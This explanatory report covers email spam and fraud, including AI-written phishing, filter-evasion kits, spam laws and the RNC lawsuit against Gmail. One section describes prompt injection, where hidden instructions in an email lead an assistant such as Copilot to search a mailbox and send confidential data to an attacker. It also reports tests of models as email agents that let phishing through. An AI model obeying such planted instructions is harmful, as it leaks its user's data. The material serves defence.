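Treating all machine-written text as spam would work only if honest senders rarely used language models. The invented detector from the discussion of spam volume catches 85% of machine-written messages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If models wrote 51% of spam and 14% of BEC, as Hao and colleagues estimated for April 2025, it would flag 44.3% of the spam and 13.6% of the BEC. The share of wanted mail it flags would depend on how many honest senders use a model.

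| Wanted mail that models wrote | Wanted mail flagged | Factor for spam | Factor for BEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2% | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 18.6% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 43.5% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

As in naive Bayes, a factor of 1 carries no information. When models write a fifth of wanted mail, a flag for machine writing is weaker evidence of spam than the word "urgent" was in the earlier example. For BEC, the factor is then below 1, so a flag makes the message slightly more likely to be genuine.

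Even at the rates in the first row, a provider that blocked every flagged message would block 6% of wanted mail and still deliver more than half the spam. It would also penalise people who use a chatbot to correct their grammar, many of whom are writing in a second language. A spam score can reasonably give machine authorship a small weight, but that weight should shrink as more honest senders use language models.

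In a badly designed test, a classifier that detects only machine writing can appear to be excellent at detecting phishing. *Phish-Master* reports an F1 score of 99.9% on machine-written phishing for a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The same classifier caught only 12% of phishing aimed at real companies. In the first test, all the phishing was machine-written and all the legitimate mail came from Enron, so the classifier may only have separated chatbot prose from office email that was more than two decades old.

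Some filters instead compare a message with the sender's usual behaviour, so a supplier's sudden change of tone or routine raises suspicion. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), AI is weakening this method too. The claim is plausible, since a model can imitate a familiar style, but Proofpoint promotes as the alternative its own approach, which looks for a message's intent.

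### Kits that test their own messages

*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that criminals can now buy to test phishing emails against spam filters and rewrite the blocked ones until they get through. The kit also removes typical signs of machine writing, which would further weaken authorship detection.

Repeated attempts could in principle get a message past a filter that checks only text. If each new version had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real versions of one message aren't independent, because they share a purpose and often a link. A version that passes a test filter may still be blocked by Gmail or Outlook, which check more than the text. Testing on those services directly is risky, because each blocked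 attempt can damage the reputation of the account or server that sent it.

The description of TheMailer shows what the kit is meant to do, but not how often its rewritten messages reach real inboxes, or whether they do so more often than ordinary phishing from the same servers. An earlier kit gives reason for caution. *Meet Bluekit* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes an all-in-one phishing kit that its sellers advertised with an AI assistant. According to daily.dev's *New Bluekit phishing service includes an AI assistant, 40 templates*, Varonis found that the AI feature was at an early stage and produced campaign outlines rather than finished campaigns.

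According to *AI vs AI* (2025), Microsoft also detected and blocked a password-stealing campaign that probably used AI-generated code to hide its harmful part. This shows that AI-generated disguise doesn't always work, but one blocked campaign can't show how many others got through.

If the kit's $6,000 price is a one-off payment, it adds 0.6 cents to the cost of each of the first million messages, far more than Storm's pharmacy spam earned per message. But a fraudster trying to redirect a single $50,000 invoice would, on average, recover the $6,000 if the kit raised the chance of success by 12 percentage points.

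## What can no filter settle by reading the message?

A fraudulent invoice can match a genuine one word for word except for the bank account number. No filter can tell the two apart without information from outside the message, such as who controls the sender's account or whether the company owes the money. Checking by phone, stronger logins and limits on software help more in such cases than better text classification.

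### The same newsletter, wanted and unwanted

Whether a message is wanted depends on the recipient. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same gardening newsletter, and 700 want it while 300 don't. A filter that uses only the text has to treat every copy alike, so it either delivers 300 unwanted messages or blocks 700 wanted ones. In general, if a share w of the recipients want a message, such a filter misclassifies at least the smaller of w and 1 − w of the copies.

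A filter can lower that minimum by using information about each recipient, but not by using a better language model. This is why Gmail adapts its filter to individual users. Even then the filter can be wrong, since someone who never opens a shop's newsletter may still want it for the occasional discount code.

The same limit applies to fraud. If a supplier and an impostor are equally likely to write the same invoice, reading it doesn't change the odds of fraud. If one in 10,000 such invoices is fraudulent, a filter that stops them all blocks 9,999 genuine invoices for each fraudulent one.

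In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested language models that handle email and noticed that they treated named colleagues and references to meetings as signs that a message was genuine. But the models had no information about the recipient's real colleagues or projects, and a fraudster can easily invent such details.

### Hijacked accounts

A fraudster who takes over a supplier's real email account can base a fake request on a real payment. Microsoft describes attackers who break in with stolen passwords, read the mail for weeks and act when a large payment is due. By then they know the amount and how the supplier usually writes. The request comes from the right address and passes every authentication check, and the new bank account may be the only thing wrong with it.

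Criminals look for such accounts on a large scale. Between 14 and 16 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) observed phishing about supposed code-of-conduct matters aimed at more than 35,000 users in over 13,000 organisations. The attackers were trying to steal sign-in tokens, which keep a user logged in. In this type of attack, the phishing page relays the victim's login to the real service and captures the token that the service issues. A one-time code doesn't prevent this, because the victim enters it on the phishing page too.

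Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* reports Microsoft's finding that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, prevents over 99% of unauthorised access attempts. Many of those attempts are probably automated trials of stolen passwords, so the figure doesn't show how well the method works against token theft. Passkeys and hardware security keys are better suited to that threat. They respond only to the genuine site's domain, so a relay page on another domain gets nothing it can use.

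These logins protect only the accounts that have them. A company can require passkeys for its own staff and still receive a false invoice from a supplier who uses a weak password.

### Fraud through legitimate services

A fraudster can also get a trusted company's servers to send the message, as with the phishing email that arrived as a Jira notification. Many online services let users write part of a notification. If a mailbox provider blocked all of a service's notifications because of one fraudulent user, it would also block those from the service's honest users.

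Services that send email for customers have the same weakness. In August 2026, a fraudster used accounts at several of them to send over a million emails in three days, according to Microsoft (2026). The services can detect such abuse more easily than the recipient's filter can, because they can see how old an account is and how suddenly its volume has grown.

Companies sometimes make the problem worse by setting their filters to accept anything that appears to come from a service they rely on. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), which covers July to September, warns that malicious messages imitating familiar business services exposed the risks of such exceptions. An exception is safer if it applies only to messages that also pass authentication, though this requirement wouldn't have stopped the Jira message.

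### Payment requests without a link

The text of many BEC messages is almost no help to a filter because a real manager might write exactly the same words. In the first quarter of 2026, 82% to 84% of BEC messages were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", according to SC Media's *Microsoft: QR code, CAPTCHA-gated phishing more than double in Q1 2026*. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million BEC attacks that quarter, so roughly 9 million were of this kind. A filter can still detect a manager's name above an unfamiliar address, but the address will be genuine if the fraudster has hijacked the manager's account.

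A fast campaign can also reach many people before filters learn from reports. Microsoft says an automated BEC campaign in the second quarter reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. At a steady rate, it would have reached over 15,000 people in the first 42 minutes, which is about the median recognition time Proofpoint gives for threats Microsoft initially missed.

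In the more elaborate August campaign, the fraudster posed as chief executives and emailed their companies' accounts departments to request a transfer of nearly $50,000. Below the request were a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow, made out to the recipient's employer, and an invented conversation between executives of the two companies. Microsoft found signs that the fraudster had used AI to build the template, such as long explanatory comments in the code, but couldn't establish how much of the content AI had written. One successful payment would have brought in about five cents for every message sent, more than the three cents Czybik's team spent on personalising an email.

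Microsoft's filter identified messages from the campaign as spam or malicious, but removed some of them only after delivery. The emails contained mistakes, including a misspelt subject line and "forwarded" messages without the usual header lines, both of which a more careful fraudster could have avoided.

The best protection is a rule that doesn't depend on how convincing the email is. The IT company Sourcepass advises finance staff to ask whether a requested change has passed the approved verification process, instead of whether the email looks real. For a change of bank details, that could mean calling the supplier on a number already on file, since the number in the email may be the fraudster's.

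Such calls cost little compared with the possible loss. Suppose one request in 1,000 to change bank details is fraudulent and would cost the company $50,000. The expected loss is then $50 per request, while a five-minute call by someone who earns $30 an hour costs $2.50. Microsoft also suggests replacing emailed invoices with a system designed to authenticate payments, which would make a false emailed invoice much less dangerous.

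Victims who have already sent money should report it at once, because the bank may still be able to stop the transfer before the criminals move the money on. According to Microsoft, the FBI's recovery team started its procedure for intercepting payments in 2,838 BEC cases within the United States in 2022, with potential losses of over $590 million. That is about $208,000 at risk per case, but it doesn't show how much the team recovered.

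### Hiding an alert among real messages

Mailbox flooding, or email bombing, fills a victim's inbox with legitimate email. Attackers typically sign the victim up for large numbers of subscriptions, according to *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365* (UrjaGandhi, 2025). The confirmations are genuine automatic replies from honest companies, so a filter that judges each one separately has good reason to deliver it. Together they can hide a warning that someone has changed a password or made a purchase.

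Suppose 1,200 confirmations arrive in an hour along with one alert from the victim's bank. At two seconds per subject line, checking them all would take the victim 40 minutes, which may be long enough for the attacker to empty the account.

A filter can recognise the flood by counting sign-up confirmations, because someone who normally gets five a week didn't suddenly subscribe to 1,200 newsletters. But moving everything that arrives during the flood to the junk folder could hide the bank's alert as well. It's safer if the bank also sends alerts through its app or by text message, and if people check their accounts directly when a flood begins.

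The flood of email can also be the first step of a longer attack. According to *Protection against multi-modal attacks with Microsoft Defender* (birchj, 2025), some attackers also contact the target through other channels, including Microsoft's workplace chat program, Teams. A stranger who offers to fix the overflowing mailbox may therefore be the person who flooded it.

### When an assistant reads the mail

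AI assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot now summarise email and draft replies, and some can act on messages by themselves. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a message that the assistant treats as an instruction. An email could, for example, cause Copilot to search the user's mailbox for confidential information and send it to the attacker, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). This is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

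Unlike ordinary phishing, prompt injection deceives software rather than a person, so it can expose the data of someone who never opens the message. Even a reader who is good at spotting fraud may miss the instruction, because it may be invisible on the screen. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

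Microsoft's email filter caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts in four weeks (Touil, 2026). Microsoft screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day (Microsoft, 2026), so this is about one email in 15 million. BEC attacks in early 2026 were over 300 times as common. The true rate of prompt injection is probably higher, since Microsoft introduced the protection only for customers on certain plans and can't count attempts it fails to recognise. The figure also doesn't show how many attempts would have worked.

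Text classification helps against the more obvious attempts. Microsoft (2026) designed its protection to detect messages meant to extract data from an assistant, discover its tools or expose its standing instructions. Ordinary email rarely has any of these aims. But a polite request for last year's sales figures could come from an auditor or a thief, and an assistant that answers email by itself might send the figures to either.

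For this reason, it matters what the assistant can do. AI agents often act with their users' permissions, as Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) points out, so an agent working for a finance chief may have access to everything the finance chief can see. Companies can limit that access. They can also use a Microsoft control that stops Copilot from drawing on external email in its answers, although Copilot then can't help with messages from customers. A less restrictive option is to let the assistant read everything but require a person's approval before it sends data or makes a payment.

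### How instructions change an assistant's mistakes

An assistant can also follow links in ordinary phishing emails. Litvak tested 11 language models as email agents that decided, without human help, whether to follow or block the links in a message. The test used 2,000 machine-written emails, half of them phishing messages with links taken from lists of real phishing sites. Each model handled every email under ten system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the assistant), for a total of 220,000 decisions. The table shows the averages for six of the prompts.

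| Standing instructions | Phishing let through | Wanted mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Be helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

One model, GPT-4o-mini, let through from under 1% to 97% of the phishing messages, depending on which of six prompts it was given. None of the prompts would be acceptable in an office. For someone who receives 100 wanted messages for every phishing message, the safest prompt would block 57 wanted messages and still let through one phishing message in 14.

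More specific instructions gave much better results at first. When Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the wanted mail. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the wanted messages in the test, which made the rule look better than it is. Real colleagues often send links to documents stored on other domains, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 such emails. It also caught only 30% of 73 phishing messages in which the two domains matched. A match, like a DMARC pass, doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest.

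Litvak then allowed the models to block a message that looked suspicious even if the domains matched. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate on the 73 messages rose to 77%, and it blocked 8.2% of the wanted mail. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of the wanted mail, so an operator can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work well with another.

Litvak concludes that instructions alone can't solve the problem. For a follow-up test, Litvak picked ten phishing messages that three models had already let through, and gave them to the same models again with the same instructions. The models let through nine, nine and seven of them. Choosing the messages this way makes the result weaker evidence for the conclusion. The models' explanations are more informative, because they described unfamiliar domains as established businesses when the models had no registration records to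 check. A tool that looks up a domain's age and reputation would give the models evidence that the fraudster's text can't supply.

Litvak chose fast, cheap models, and stronger current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. A normal filter would also remove much of the phishing before it reached an assistant.

### Does staff training help?

The evidence on training is mixed. Litvak cites a controlled study by Rozema and Davis (2025) of 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive lessons significantly reduced clicks on phishing emails. The measured effects were close to zero, and a big improvement would probably have shown up in a sample that large. The drop in clicks on password-reset emails at Braunschweig after earlier training is only weak evidence that training helps. Microsoft still recommends training, according to SC Media.

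Click rates may not measure the most useful things training can teach. An employee can't spot a fake when the message comes from a supplier's real account, but can learn to call the supplier before changing its bank details.

Training could also get more people to report suspicious mail, which protects colleagues who haven't opened it yet. If 100 employees receive the same phishing email and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. That rises to 99% if training increases each person's chance to 5%. Reporting helps less when a campaign targets only a few people in each organisation. The April campaign targeted fewer than three per organisation on average, and with three recipients, a 5% reporting rate gives only a 14% chance that anyone reports the email.

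## Do rules for bulk senders reduce spam?

Laws against spam seem to restrain companies that regulators can find, and the largest mailbox providers' rules have greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. There is much weaker evidence that either has reduced spam overall, and almost none that either has reduced fraud.

### Opt-out and consent laws

Under the CAN-SPAM Act, an American company may email strangers until they opt out. If it hires another company to send the mail, the law can hold both liable, according to the FTC. The Act also sets criminal penalties, including prison, for some spammers' methods, such as sending mail through other people's computers without permission or registering email accounts with false information.

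The European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before the first marketing email, except when a company writes to its own customers. According to Freshfields' *Consent required?* (2026), this exception applies only if the company obtained the address in the context of a sale, advertises similar products, and lets the customer object both when it collects the address and in every later message.

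In November 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this exception broadly. A Romanian news site gave readers a few extra articles a month if they created a free account, and sent them a daily newsletter unless they objected. The court held that the site had obtained the addresses in the context of a sale, because the free account was meant to advertise a paid subscription. For people who register for a free service like this one, European law now works much like the American opt-out rule.

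Canada's anti-spam law, known as CASL, took effect in July 2014. It requires either express consent or consent implied by something the recipient did, such as buying from the company in the past two years, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. A sender who claims to have consent has to prove it, as the CRTC's *Notice of Violation* in one 2025 case points out. (The CRTC is Canada's telecommunications regulator.)

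| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before the first marketing email | Not required | Required, except for existing customers | Required, but a recent purchase can imply it |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per email | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover under the general data protection law, the GDPR | C$10 million per violation for a business, C$1 million for an individual |
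| Who enforces it | FTC, state attorneys general, internet providers | National regulators | CRTC, Competition Bureau, Privacy Commissioner |

Actual penalties are far below these limits. According to the security vendor Adaptive Security, the largest under CAN-SPAM is the $2.95 million that the camera maker Verkada paid in 2024, and the law allows a penalty that large for 56 emails.

The CRTC imposed a little over C$3.6 million in penalties in the first eleven years of Canada's anti-spam legislation (CASL), according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s anti-spam legislation Performance Measurement Report 2024-2025* (2025). A business can face a penalty of almost three times that total for a single violation. In the last of those years, Canadians submitted 414,630 complaints and the CRTC imposed about C$137,000 in penalties, or 33 cents per complaint. The CRTC's *Enforcing Canada’s Anti-Spam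 Legislation (CASL)* (2026) lists another 189,908 complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, 11 warning or information letters, and no penalties. The CRTC says it intends to take stronger measures.

European regulators have been more active. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 275 investigations into electronic marketing in 2025, 88% more than the year before, according to emailexpert's *Ireland's DPC reports a sharp jump in direct-marketing enforcement*. In July 2026, Italy's privacy regulator fined a consumer publisher €280,000, partly for sending adverts to people who had never finished registering on its website (MLex's *Altroconsumo Edizioni fined €280,000 by Italian privacy watchdog over email marketing* (2026)).

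### What happened to the volume of spam?

*CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) tested whether the monthly number of spam messages changed when the Act took effect in January 2004, using 2.07 million messages that trap addresses received between 1998 and 2008. It found no significant change, but the test could easily have missed a large effect. Converted from logarithms, the estimate is a 12% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 55% fall to a 69% rise.

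Few spammers obeyed the Act either. Kigerl cites a sample in which 14.3% of unsolicited adverts met the Act's requirements six months after it took effect, and only 5.7% two years later. The FTC, however, told Congress in 2005 that spam had begun to decrease. According to Mark (2005), in *FTC*, the agency admitted that better filtering might have contributed more than the law.

*Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) compared 5.5 million spam messages with monthly news reports of enforcement. Less spam arrived in the month after trials and convictions increased. More total days in detention were also associated with less spam, but a larger number of reported detentions was associated with more. Fines made no measurable difference. Kigerl suggests that short detentions make the punishment look trivial, and recommends longer sentences. The evidence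 for that recommendation is weak, because the correlations are mixed and botnet takedowns also caused large swings in spam during those years.

Canada offers better evidence that a consent law changes what people receive. The security company Cloudmark found that after CASL took effect, spam sent from Canada fell by 37% and Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds. Spam's share of the email they received was almost unchanged, at 16.5% before and 16.6% after. Because total email fell, the amount of spam fell too, although ITBusiness.ca reports no significant change in that amount. For every 1,000 messages that Canadians used to receive, spam would have fallen from 165 to 118 and other mail from 835 to 592.

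Most of the missing mail wasn't spam by Cloudmark's definition. The company thinks much of it came from marketers who had been adding people to their lists through checkboxes that were easy to overlook. In its *Report Demonstrates Initial Effectiveness of Canadian Spam Reduction Law*, CIPPIC welcomes a 24% reduction in this "grey area" mail. That figure probably represents the 243 non-spam messages missing from the original 1,000. If so, it includes mail that people wanted. SPAMfighter cites a survey in which 10% of businesses had stopped email marketing because of the law.

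Before Canada's anti-spam law took effect, Cloudmark's *Canadian Anti Spam Law (CASL)* predicted no significant reduction in spam. Geist (2015) reports in *Study Reports Big Drop in Spam Following Canadian Anti-Spam Law Implementation* that, after the law took effect, the company suggested other countries could copy it. However, Cloudmark's figures only compare spam before and after the law, and spam from one country can also fall because spammers move to servers in another.

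### Why marketers obey and criminals don't

Suppose breaking the rules earns a sender $10,000 and the penalty is $500,000. A shop with a registered office might have a 10% chance of getting caught, which makes its expected penalty $50,000, so it will probably comply. A gang that sends through infected computers in another country might have a 0.1% chance. Its expected penalty is $500, so it comes out $9,500 ahead on average.

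The gang is also already committing fraud, which usually carries heavier penalties than omitting a postal address. It can't comply with the rules without giving up the fraud, because a phishing message has to hide its real sender to deceive people. Legitimate companies mostly follow CAN-SPAM, according to Cloudmark's *Ten Years of CAN-SPAM*.

Spam laws are harder to enforce across borders. CASL covers spam sent into Canada from anywhere, but more than half of the spam Canadians received in Cloudmark's data came from the United States, where the CRTC depends on other agencies for help. Enforcement in the United States is rare even against domestic senders. Kigerl attributes this to the FTC's lack of money and to internet providers having little to gain from suing, because recipients bear most of the cost of spam.

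### The mailbox providers' own rules

A mailbox provider can refuse mail without finding out who sent it. In October 2023 Google announced requirements for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. From 2024, these senders have had to:

- authenticate their mail with SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and use a "From" domain that matches an authenticated one
- let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and act on the request within two days
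- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that messages from all parts of a domain count together, and that a sender who reaches 5,000 messages once remains a bulk sender permanently. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time but set no fixed threshold. Its product director told senders that any organisation regularly sending mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender, according to Mailgun, which sells a sending service. Microsoft followed in May 2025, requiring domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, including Outlook.com, to pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

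Google began with temporary errors on a small portion of non-compliant mail and gradual rejections from April 2024 (TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*). In November 2025 it began enforcing the same requirements more strictly (Spam Resource's *Google warns*, 2025). By September 2026, according to Bird's *Google's email sender guidelines*, senders were learning about their mistakes from outright rejections, where previously they might only have noticed more of their mail going to spam. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes a similar progression from the junk folder to rejection.

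However, only failing the technical requirements leads directly to rejection. A bulk sender to Gmail with too many complaints or no one-click unsubscribe loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. The higher a sender's complaint rate, the more likely its future mail is to land in the spam folder.

### The complaint limit in a mailing of 100,000

If a shop sends 100,000 messages to Gmail users in one day and all of them reach the inbox, it should get fewer than 100 complaints. The maximum is 300. If 301 people complain, Google won't help with delivery problems until the shop's complaint rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

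The complaint limit is less strict than it sounds, because many people delete unwanted mail without reporting it. If one annoyed recipient in 20 complains, 300 complaints mean that 6,000 people didn't want the message. The limit can be harsher on a small sender. A charity that once sent 5,000 messages in a day and now sends 300 a day is still a bulk sender, and one complaint gives it a rate of 0.33%.

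The limit does much less against a fraudster who doesn't need the domain for long, because complaints come after the messages have arrived and a seven-day wait only matters to someone who wants to keep using the same domain. If 4% of 100,000 recipients click and 1% of those pay $200 each, the mailing brings in $8,000. A convincing fraudulent email may also get fewer complaints than an irritating advert.

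### Has there been less spam, or only less unauthenticated mail?

Google began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, and reported that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google reported a further fall of 65% after the 2024 rules, with 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. It also reported that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

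These results are impressive, but the number of unauthenticated messages also falls when senders set up authentication. Suppose that of every 100 unauthenticated messages, 70 are newsletters from badly configured businesses and 30 are forgeries. If 60 of the newsletters become authenticated and five of the forgeries disappear, unauthenticated mail falls by 65%, but only five fewer messages are sent.

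Measures of spam itself, such as Kaspersky's estimate of its share of email and Google's count of blocked messages, have hardly changed since the rules took effect. The rules could have reduced spam modestly without these figures showing it, because neither is precise and filters were changing at the same time.

The APWG's count of phishing sites and reported American losses to BEC both rose slightly between 2024 and 2025. Fraud might have grown faster without the rules, but they were unlikely to have much effect on BEC. Google's requirements don't apply to mail sent to Workspace accounts, which companies use, and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* likewise describes a rule for mail to consumer addresses.

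### Objections to the providers' rules

Small organisations may not have anyone who understands authentication. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders hadn't heard of the new Gmail and Yahoo requirements. Many of them were probably too small for the rules to apply, and others can have a sending service do most of the technical work, so the burden on most senders is modest. But recipients lose wanted mail when a sender gets authentication wrong. One reader who commented on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* nearly missed an important message from a journal because Outlook had blocked it, and found no way to override the block. Another wrote that a ticket seller's verification email never arrived at an address that forwards to Outlook.com. Both reports are anecdotes. The second reader was only guessing at the cause, though forwarding is a known weakness of SPF.

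A few companies also have great power over who can send email. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to tech360.tv, so a business that relies on email can't realistically ignore its rules. No legislature voted on the 0.3% limit, and Google considers requests for help only from senders who already meet every requirement. Google responds that it built the requirements on open standards that benefit users of every provider. It also publishes the rules and returns an error code that gives the reason for each rejection. This is a good answer on authentication, which senders can check independently, but a weaker one on complaints, which only Google can count.

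Fraudsters can also comply with these rules. The CRTC warns that domains resembling those of banks and delivery companies are "easy to buy", and whoever buys one can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. The rules still force fraudsters to use a domain they control, which a provider can then block, but each domain costs less than a dollar. The CRTC has started to pressure domain registration companies, warning that they can be liable under Canadian law if they facilitate phishing knowingly or through negligence.

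### Do any of these rules cover text written by AI?

None of these laws or provider requirements treats machine-written text differently from human-written text. Canadian regulators have discussed the subject, for example at a 2024 summit that considered how AI could amplify deceptive marketing. The Canadian government's report on CASL repeats the OECD's overstated claim about how much spam AI generates.

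The rules still apply when software words every message differently. CAN-SPAM covers single commercial emails as well as bulk mailings, so every email from an "AI sales representative" has to include an opt-out. Google counts the messages a domain sends, whether or not they are alike. In the EU and Canada, the legality of marketing email usually depends on whether the recipient consented. In May 2026 Italy's regulator fined a sole trader €1,500 for sending marketing email to addresses obtained through the sales platform Apollo.io, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Francesco Gagliardi* (2026). At least one recipient had never agreed to be in Apollo's database, and using a language model to write the emails wouldn't have changed that.

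## Who should be responsible for stopping fraudulent email?

Up to four companies have a chance to stop an email fraud before it succeeds: the developer of the model that wrote the message, the service that sent it, the provider that delivered it and the bank that moved the money. The victim still usually bears the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For fraud by bank transfer that is often a bank, because banks can see where the money is going. But a bank that must repay victims will hold up more legitimate payments to avoid missing fraud, and a mailbox provider that must repay them will block more legitimate mail.

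### Mailbox providers

Google and Microsoft can check one more message for a tiny fraction of a cent. They can also see a campaign arrive in thousands of mailboxes at once, which no single recipient can do, and remove the remaining copies after the first reports. But they don't know whether a company owes the money on an invoice, and blocking more fraud means losing more wanted mail.

A filter's threshold for blocking a message should depend on how the cost of losing a wanted message compares with the cost of delivering a fraudulent one. The second cost varies with the type of fraud. Suppose losing a wanted message costs its recipient $2. If 4% of recipients click on a bulk fraud, 1% of those pay and each payer loses $200, an average copy does eight cents of damage. Losing a wanted message is then 25 times as bad, so the filter should block only when the probability of fraud is above about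 96%. If one false invoice in 1,000 succeeds and costs $50,000, an average copy does $50 of damage, and the filter should block when the probability is above about 4%.

If an email provider had to repay fraud victims but owed nothing for blocking mail people wanted, it would save money by blocking anything with the slightest chance of being fraud. The risk of losing customers would only partly restrain it, since people often don't notice when an email fails to reach their inbox.

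American law currently puts little pressure on providers to block more email or less. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people write, so a victim who sued a provider for delivering a fraudulent email would probably lose. A separate clause protects services that act in good faith to block material they consider objectionable. The best-known challenge to the second protection came from a political party that thought Gmail was blocking too much email.

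### Republican National Committee v. Google

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022 for sending its fundraising emails to Gmail users' spam folders. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2023), the committee alleged that nearly all its mail went to spam at the end of each month, when its appeals raise the most money. The committee first noticed the pattern in December 2021.

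Google suggested several causes, including user complaints, the frequency of the emails and a fault in the RNC's authentication. The committee replied that its contractors had found no such fault and no rise in complaints. Google's advice improved delivery in general, but the drop at the end of the month continued.

As a test, the RNC also sent two groups of people emails with the same text and sender but links to different versions of its donation page. Emails linking to one version reached inboxes at a normal rate, while almost all of those linking to the other went to spam. The RNC conceded that this suggested Google wasn't filtering by what the emails communicated. The result fits a filter that scores links, although one group may also have complained more than the other.

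The main evidence of bias came from a North Carolina State University study, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used more than a hundred accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo to subscribe to candidates' mailing lists during the 2020 campaign. The RNC's complaint cites their finding that Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Axios reported in *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) that Yahoo and Outlook flagged Democratic mail more often.

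A filter with no political information could produce the same difference in spam rates if Republican campaigns emailed more people who hadn't asked for their mail. The researchers wrote that they had no reason to believe any of the services had created the biases deliberately. They also found that Gmail's filter responded to users' actions much faster than the other two.

Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the suit in August 2023, with permission to amend parts of it. He held that a provider may consider bulk marketing objectionable even when the recipients once signed up for it, and that a sender's compliance with the CAN-SPAM Act doesn't oblige the provider to deliver its mail. He found the remaining question, whether Google acted in good faith, relatively close. But he called the claim of political hostility "pure speculation", partly because Google had spent nearly a year trying to help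 the committee.

The RNC returned with new allegations that the diversions had stopped as soon as it sued, although it was sending even more mail before the November election, and that Google's own data put its complaint rate within the recommended limits. Goldman's *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection* describes the second ruling, in July 2024. Calabretta now found bad faith plausible enough that Section 230 couldn't end the case at that stage, but dismissed it anyway because no law the committee had cited forbade the alleged conduct. California's rules for common carriers, such as railways, don't extend to email, and its civil rights act doesn't cover political affiliation.

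The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026. The judges noted that the RNC wasn't a Gmail user, and that a duty of care towards senders "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering activity" (Goldman, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*).

The courts never decided whether Gmail's filter was biased, because the case ended before either side had to prove anything. The 2024 ruling weakened providers' protection. Goldman, a law professor and a harsh critic of the suit, objects that any spammer can now invent a story about bad faith and draw a provider into expensive litigation. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported Google in the appeal, argued that courts aren't equipped to second-guess filters. That is a good reason for judges not to set spam thresholds, but it means a sender with a real grievance has to rely on the provider's own explanation.

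### The FTC's letter and the blocklist

The FTC took up the complaint while the appeal was pending. In August 2025, its chairman warned the head of Google's parent company that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). Ferguson relied on press reports that Gmail had flagged emails linking to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, while delivering similar emails linking to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. He raised the possibility of an investigation but didn't find that Google had broken the law.

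A Google spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said that the company's filters use objective signals, such as how often people mark an email as spam, and treat all senders alike. Le Mahieu's *Google Promises Change After 'Abuse List' Labeled GOP Emails 'Dangerous'* reports that in a later letter, Google traced the warning label to a combination of signals, including a blocklist from the Dutch company SURBL that had listed the fundraising platform. Google told the FTC that it had stopped using the blocklist.

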